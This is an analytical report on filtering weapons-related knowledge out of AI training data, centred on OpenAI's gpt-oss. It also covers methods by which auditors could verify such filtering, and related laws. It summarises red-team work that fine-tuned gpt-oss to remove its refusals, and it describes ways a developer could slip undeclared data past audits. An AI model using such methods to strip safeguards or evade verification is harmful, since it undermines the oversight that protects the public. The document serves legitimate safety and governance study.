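The most detailed public account of how a leading company filters weapons-related training data concerns gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) content. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of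 Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted to know how dangerous a skilled group with at least a million dollars' worth of computing could make the larger gpt-oss model. They trained one version by rewarding it for answering requests that the model would normally refuse, which brought refusals close to zero. They gave another version the same training and also had it practice using a web browser and doing biology tasks. The biology tasks included answering WMDP questions and finding errors that another AI model had inserted into laboratory protocols.

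The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, but lower on three other internal tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model could meaningfully help novices make a known biological threat. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

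This experiment is weak evidence about the filter, because a model with a browser can look up facts that the filter removed. Wallace and colleagues tested the filter more directly by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that was about equally good at general science and mathematics tests. OpenAI had not reduced o4-mini's biology data in the same way, so they expected o4-mini to do better on biology after the same training not to refuse requests. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

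Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They also see a possible advantage, since an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology text. Casper and colleagues cite the result as an example of ineffective filtering.

The evidence is weaker than that description suggests. The two models' biology data are known to differ because some datasets were halved, not because of the CBRN filter. OpenAI built that filter for GPT-4o, an earlier model. If it also used the filter for o4-mini, the comparison could not show the filter's effect. The models may also differ in many other ways, which could easily have hidden a small effect.

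Halving the data is also much milder than removing it. By Marosi and Antal's formula, a model trained on half of a skill's examples keeps at least half its odds of being right. If it would have scored 80 percent with all the examples, it would still score at least 67 percent. The drop would be smaller if other text taught some of the same knowledge, which it may have, since OpenAI had reduced only several datasets. The result is therefore compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that removing nearly all the relevant documents has a large effect.

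A better experiment would be to train a second copy of gpt-oss without the filter. OpenAI reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors and the smaller one slightly more than a tenth as many. At $4 an hour, a copy of the larger model would cost about $8.4 million and the smaller one roughly $900,000, which is about the low end of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed for an attacker.

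OpenAI also justified the release by comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models, several of which were nearly as good at biology. Reflection AI used the same kind of comparison to rate Beam's effect on biological risk as limited. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, but it gives developers less reason to filter. If people can already download one model that knows virology, removing virology from another model's training data prevents little misuse and still makes that model less useful.

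### Does the complaint from 2025 still hold?

O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that no developer had given precise details of how it filtered dangerous knowledge out of its training data. The table shows what developers have reported about seven models or model families.

| Model | Filtering for weapons knowledge | Method | Amount removed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | Yes, CBRN | Moderation tool and classifiers | Not given | Not given |
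| gpt-oss (2025) | Yes, mainly biology, in pretraining | GPT-4o's filters; reduced biology data | About half of several datasets; not given for the filters | No visible effect from the reduction; not given for the filters |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Not mentioned | None described | Not given | Not given |
| Grok 4.20 (2026) | Not mentioned | None described | Not given | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Target of filtering not named | Classification | Not given | Not given |
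| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not mentioned in the section on training data | None described | Not given | Not given |
| Beam (2026) | Tailored detection planned for later models | None described | Not given | Not given |

The complaint still holds for these models. The gpt-oss documents come closest to addressing it, but they omit the share of text that the CBRN filters removed, the filters' error rates and any measurement of their effect. They also don't specify whether OpenAI filtered the specialised data that developers often add late in training. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered and how much computing power the filtering used, which makes it hard to work out why filtering succeeds in one model and fails in another.

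Developers may filter more than they report. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked with O'Brien, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies could certainly do this kind of filtering, "and who knows if they do it".

Some developers of biological models have been more open. Evo 2's developers named the group of viruses they had left out of the training data, so other researchers knew which abilities to test.

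### Reasons for secrecy and for disclosure

Biderman attributes the companies' silence to competition and copyright. Developers spend heavily on finding the mixture of data that produces the best model, and a detailed account of what they removed would help rivals infer what they kept. It could also become evidence in a copyright lawsuit, because a company that reported removing 40,000 papers from a publisher's journals would be admitting that it had copied them.

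Security is another reason to withhold details. A list of removed documents would show someone who wanted to make a weapon what to read, and a list of search terms could help an attacker choose data for fine-tuning a model. Wallace and colleagues faced a similar problem when they published their work on making gpt-oss more dangerous. They described their methods only in general terms, withheld the altered models, and judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk.

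Companies may also have less creditable reasons for describing their safety filtering vaguely. A developer that measured its filter might find that it hardly worked, as OpenAI found with its reduced biology data, and one that claimed to have removed dangerous knowledge could be embarrassed if outsiders then found it in the model.

None of these reasons is a strong argument against publishing how much data a company filtered and how that affected its models. A company could report the share of documents and tokens it removed at each stage of training, the general type of filter, its estimated precision and recall, and the test scores of models trained with and without filtering. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that a filter removed 5 percent of the documents. Rivals would learn little about the rest of the data, and publishers would not learn whose work it contained.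 O'Brien and colleagues published most of these figures for their own models.

Such figures would help other developers avoid filters that don't work. They would also help users such as hospitals, which should know before choosing a model whether filtering has removed much of its knowledge of virology. For open-weight models, the figures would help governments and researchers judge how much protection remains after someone has trained away the refusals.

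The effects of filtering matter more than the amount of data removed, because a company could remove a tenth of its data and leave the most dangerous papers in, or remove one document in a thousand and catch nearly all of them. Training an unfiltered copy of every large model would be too expensive, but a developer could train pairs of smaller models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, as Chen and colleagues did, and report how the effect changed with model size.

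## Can outsiders check the data, and does the law require it?

An outside auditor can check some of a developer's claims about its training data. However, the strongest methods depend on records made during training, and researchers have tried them mostly on small models. The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York require developers to describe their data or their safety measures, but don't give outsiders regular access to the data. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and some of those audits could cover training data.

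### What an auditor has to establish

If a company claims that it filtered weapons-related biology out of a model's training data, an auditor first has to establish that the model was trained on the dataset on the company's servers and on no other data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust for training data, describes an obvious way to cheat. A developer could train a model on a private collection that the auditor never sees, then continue training it on the approved data.

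The auditor then has to confirm that the filter ran on all the data, including the specialised data that developers add late in training. Dangerous material could still remain, because a company can run its filter exactly as described and miss a quarter of the relevant papers. To check for missed material, someone has to search the filtered data again with a different tool.

Hausenloy and colleagues point out that data is much easier to hide than computing power. A large training run needs a data centre, while a dataset fits on ordinary hard drives and anyone can copy it. An auditor is unlikely to find an undeclared dataset by searching, so they need evidence that connects the declared data to the finished model's weights.

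### Supervised access and samples

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor works under supervision on the company's own machines and can run a classifier over the data, read what it flags and inspect the filter's code. Gomez and colleagues suggest clean rooms, tiered access and time limits for such audits, because deeper technical access allows a better audit but increases the security risk. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), regulators can check how a developer processed its data by reading the source code, but they need access to the data itself to confirm whether it includes a particular work.

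An auditor with supervised access can see what the files contain but can't confirm from this that the model was trained on them. Supervised access also reveals to the auditor everything in the files they open, including the most dangerous passages.

The UK government suggested using a synthetic dataset, which would expose much less. But the developer would create it, and would leave out the passages that a weapons auditor most needs to see. A random sample of real documents is better evidence, provided that the auditor picks the documents and the developer can't swap them.

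Hashes can prevent a developer from swapping documents. The developer computes a hash, a short code, for every document, then hashes the codes in pairs and repeats this until one code remains. It gives that final code to the auditor before training. Later, the auditor picks documents at random, and the developer hands over each one with the other codes needed to recompute the final code. For a dataset of 410 million documents, that takes about 29 codes per document. If the developer has changed a document, the recomputed code won't match the one the auditor already has. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) recommends such a tree of hashes so that a developer need reveal only the documents an auditor asks for.

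As with the illegal links in LAION-5B, though, a random sample will probably miss very rare material.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The processor then signs a statement containing a hash of the program, so an outsider can verify which program ran. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, used this technology to certify work on language models, including data preparation and training. One signed statement can certify that

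filtered data = filter(original data)

and another that a certain model came from training on the filtered data. Together they connect the filter to the weights, and the auditor sees only hashes.

Large datasets don't fit in the secure memory, so the program has to read records from an ordinary disk, where someone could alter them. Training also reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash. The researchers therefore hash each record as the program reads it and multiply the results:

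fingerprint = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n)

Here dᵢ is a record, i is its position in the dataset, and the multiplication uses a number system with a fixed, very large number of elements. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the same dataset always gives the same fingerprint. Swapping two records changes the fingerprint because the calculation includes their positions.

The extra work took up less than 11 percent of the running time for common operations. The slowdown was greater when preparing data read from disk, which took 379 seconds instead of 236 for a small collection of novels. Frontier developers would face this greater slowdown because their datasets are far too big for secure memory. The prototype used one Nvidia H100 processor, and the only model the researchers trained from scratch had 124 million parameters. Older machines have secure areas only in their central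 processors, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) says full-scale training there is often impractical. It proposes running the heavy computation on ordinary graphics processors and recomputing random parts of it in the secure area.

The signed statements would not show whether the filter worked well. To check this, an auditor could supply a second classifier, run it inside the secure area and receive only the number of documents it flagged. This would be a modest extension of the system Chantasantitam and colleagues built, which can already certify statistics about a dataset.

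A more serious weakness is that they exclude physical attacks on the hardware and attacks that extract secrets indirectly, for instance from the timing of operations. A cloud customer may reasonably ignore the risk of someone tampering with the circuit boards, but an auditor can't, because the company under audit may own the building. The machines would probably have to be in a place that neither side controls alone.

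### Statistical evidence from the training run

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's method needs no special hardware. The developer gives the auditor a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The auditor could check the transcript by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

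The cheaper test relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document d and a saved copy of the weights W, the researchers define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d

In a 124-million-parameter model, memorisation of each stretch of training data was highest in the copy saved just after the model trained on it, and then faded. This peak is missing for documents that the developer claims to have used but skipped. Testing for the peak could detect omissions as small as 5 percent of a stretch. The test needs only 1 percent of the data, and together with the checks on data order it takes about 1.3 percent as much computation as the original training.

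A dishonest developer might instead look for a different dataset that seems to lead to the same weights. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the data itself determine the starting weights and the order of the documents, through a random seed:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

H is a hash function and r is a number that the developer chooses. If the developer later changes one character in one document, the seed changes completely, and the saved weights no longer match the order that the new seed produces.

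For dangerous capabilities, undeclared training data is the greater worry, and the method is much weaker at detecting it. The auditor can't test whether a model has memorized documents that the auditor doesn't know about. Retraining one stretch and comparing the weights reveals additions, and in the experiments it detected a 5 percent addition of computer code. But the auditor can retrain only a few stretches. A large addition changes the weights abruptly, which shows the auditor where to look, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of data added in a few stretches would go undetected. A few thousand virology papers in a dataset of trillions of tokens could be such an addition.

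The auditor also receives the data, weights and code. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, predicts that developers would refuse to reveal these. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model produces that data during training, so the checks would not reveal whether a company had used reinforcement learning to train a model on hacking tasks.

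### Recording each step

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, try to detect undeclared data by recording every update to the weights. For each update, their software stores a hash of the data batch and a fingerprint of the weights before and after. It links the records in a chain so that nobody can remove one unnoticed. It then recomputes a random selection of the updates, 1 percent in the main tests, to check that the declared data produces the recorded change.

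The weight fingerprint is much smaller than the weights. For each weight matrix W, the software computes WQ, where Q is a fixed matrix with fewer columns, and hashes the result. A change ΔW leaves the fingerprint unchanged only if ΔWQ = 0, and the researchers prove that such a change must alter many weights. When they trained a 100-million-parameter model to evade the fingerprint, the software still detected every attack they report.

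Their system caught secretly added data that Choi and colleagues' statistical test missed. It made training of a two-billion-parameter model at most 1.19 times slower and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The chance of detection depends on how many updates used false data. If the software checks each update with probability p, and k updates are false but otherwise leave no trace, then

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

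When p is 1 percent, the chance of detection is 95 percent for 300 false updates. But large models can take in a lot of text per update. The attack that restored a filtered model's knowledge of weapons-related biology used about 187 million tokens. At 4 million tokens per update, a developer could fit that much text into 47 updates, and the chance of detection would be only 38 percent. Checking 5 percent of the updates would raise that chance to 91 percent.

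An auditor can also use the record to check whether the developer trained on a particular text. The check compares hashes, so it would miss a laboratory method that had been reworded. The practical version of the system depends on a disguised program that runs on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter the program. This assumption is easier to accept in their main application, checking the claims in research papers, than in an audit of a company with billions of dollars at stake.

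### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that a mathematical statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It could reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy, but the auditor has to check exactly what was proved. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every update used the committed data from proofs of a single property of the training or the model.

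Proving every training update is more useful for a data audit than proving a single property of the final weights, but it takes far more computation. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with 6.9 billion parameters would need up to 12 minutes per update, or about two years for 100,000 updates. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a single-property proof, which shows that the committed weights reach a claimed score on text the auditor can specify. The computation needed doesn't increase with the length of training, but the proof doesn't show which data produced the weights.

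The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that comes closer to what a weapons audit needs. The developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can then request the result of a calculation on the hidden data, which could be a count of the documents that a classifier flags. As with secure hardware, the count would be only as accurate as the classifier.

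| Method | What it can show | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | What the files contain and how the filter works | Everything the auditor opens |
| Synthetic dataset | Rough composition, if the developer is honest | Little real data |
| Random sample with hashes | How common a type of document is, unless it is rare | The documents in the sample |
| Secure hardware | Which filter ran and which data trained the model | Hashes and signed statements |
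| Training transcript | That the declared data was used, but not that small additions are absent | Data, weights and code |
| Record of every update | That few updates used undeclared data | Hashes and fingerprints |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The exact statement that the developer proves | Only that the statement is true |

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Testing a finished model can sometimes prove that a document was in its training data. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) describes how the New York Times, in its copyright case, showed that AI models could produce text very close to its own articles. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, it almost certainly trained on a copy.

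A model's failure to reproduce a document or show knowledge of its contents doesn't prove that the document was left out of training. A model learns from most documents without being able to recite them, and Choi and colleagues found that even its brief memory of a document starts to fade soon after it trains on it. One document among hundreds of millions may leave no detectable trace in the final weights. The developer may also have suppressed the knowledge with refusal training or unlearning. And a model may have learned about a dangerous subject from harmless documents, so a high score on a test of that subject doesn't prove that the filter failed.

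The speed of relearning gives some evidence about whether data was removed. If a little fine-tuning brings back facts that aren't in the fine-tuning data, as it does after unlearning, it is hard to believe that the developer removed all the relevant data. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the data was absent. Rosati and colleagues showed that rewriting a model's weights in an equivalent form can change how quickly it learns, so a developer could slow relearning without having removed the data.

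An auditor also needs a baseline for the model's learning speed. The best baseline is an identical model trained on unfiltered data, which only the developer could provide. The auditor could instead measure how quickly the model learns facts discovered after its training ended. If it learns virology much faster than those facts, its training data probably included some virology. The two subjects would have to be equally difficult, and the filtering studies did not try this test, so it could prompt a closer inspection of the data but could not replace one.

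### What the laws require

A law can require a developer to describe its data, publish a safety framework, or let someone inspect the data. Only inspection would directly test a claim about filtering.

| Law | Description of data | Safety framework | Inspection of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Public summary, with more detail for regulators | Yes, for signatories with the most capable models | Not routine |
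| California AB 2013 | Public summary | No | No |
| California SB 53 | No | Yes | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Yes | No |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No | Yes | Possible within an annual audit, but not specified |

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is the form that OpenAI and xAI filled in. The summary covers the sources and types of data and the measures for copyright and illegal content. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet their other duties. Signatories keep more detailed documents for the EU's AI Office, including an account of how they selected and cleaned their data. Those with the most capable models also write a safety framework. The code includes filtering training data as an example of a safety measure, so a company can choose others.

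The AI Office can demand further information, but *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* describes the office's oversight as driven mainly by complaints, with no proactive audits of training datasets. Complaints may work tolerably for copyright, because an author can recognise stolen text, but nobody is similarly placed to notice that a filter missed some virology papers. The code also requires signatories to make their board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that they manage severe risks properly but, as Gomez and colleagues explain, lets companies decide who does the checking.

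California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and whether and why the developer cleaned or modified it. A company that filters its data for safety would arguably have to say so, but not how much it removed or how well the filter worked. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but lets them decide whether to include filtering in the framework.

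New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Earlier drafts required third-party audits, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits them. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules.

### The Illinois audits

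Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Starting in January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the company or be paid based on the result.

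The act doesn't require auditors to inspect training data. But it requires a developer to follow its own framework, and gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. If the developer promises in its framework to remove weapons-related text before training, an auditor could hardly confirm compliance without examining the filter and some of the data. If the developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor may have no reason to look at either. The act may therefore discourage developers from making specific promises about data.

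Misleading claims carry some risk even without an audit. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that announced a filter but never ran it would probably break this rule.

The act's definitions limit which models the audits cover. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors to train. Even if each processor had performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly its maximum speed in a common number format, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of the threshold. The audits would therefore probably not cover a model like this, although filtering matters most for open-weight models. The act also excludes specialised protein and genome models, because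 it covers only models designed for general use.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information a model provides if substantially similar information is publicly accessible elsewhere. Most pretraining text comes from the public web, so a developer could argue that much of what a weapons filter would remove falls under this exclusion. The argument is weaker when a model combines scattered papers into expert advice that nobody has published.

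It is also unclear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, argue that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. The auditor needs experts in frontier model safety on staff, and an audit of a weapons filter would also need biologists and chemists. Few of these people are independent of the companies.

### Secrecy, privacy and security

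Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, accepts that public disclosure can do commercial harm by revealing trade secrets, but argues that companies can give the public a limited description and give a fuller one to a government or another trusted body. Sixteen companies agreed to this principle at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Belfield suggests, for example, that a company could report before training how much biological sequence data it plans to use. This would take little extra work because the company already has the information.

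Hausenloy and colleagues would go further and require developers above a certain threshold to disclose their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to a third-party evaluator. This addresses the objection about competitors better than the one about lawsuits, since a copyright holder could ask a court for the evaluator's records. Those records would reveal less if they contained counts and hashes instead of lists of documents.

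Privacy is a reason to limit what auditors can read. Web data contains the names, addresses and medical details of people who never agreed to an audit. The UK government also warned that criminals could use tools for finding private information in large datasets. But an auditor looking for weapons knowledge seldom needs personal details, and can search mostly with software and read only the passages it flags.

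The security objection is the strongest, because each additional person or organisation that holds the dangerous passages is a target for theft. The Illinois General Assembly responded to such concerns by letting developers require that auditors work on the premises and not copy or remove material. Secure hardware could reduce the risk further by giving the auditor only a count, though a specialist would still have to read a few passages to judge whether the count was meaningful.

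Illinois requires companies to publish a summary of the audit and a copy of the report, but they may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. New York has a nearly identical rule for the documents that developers publish there (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). These exceptions are reasonable for a list of dangerous papers, but withholding the share of documents that a filter removed would be harder to justify.

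Illinois requires companies to keep the full audit report while they offer the model and for five years afterwards. The audit provisions don't require them to keep the training data, the filter's code or the saved weights. A company that wants auditors to check its filtering in 2028 needs to keep all three for the models it trains before then. It also has to record the hashes before each run, because nobody can prove afterwards that a hash existed at the time.
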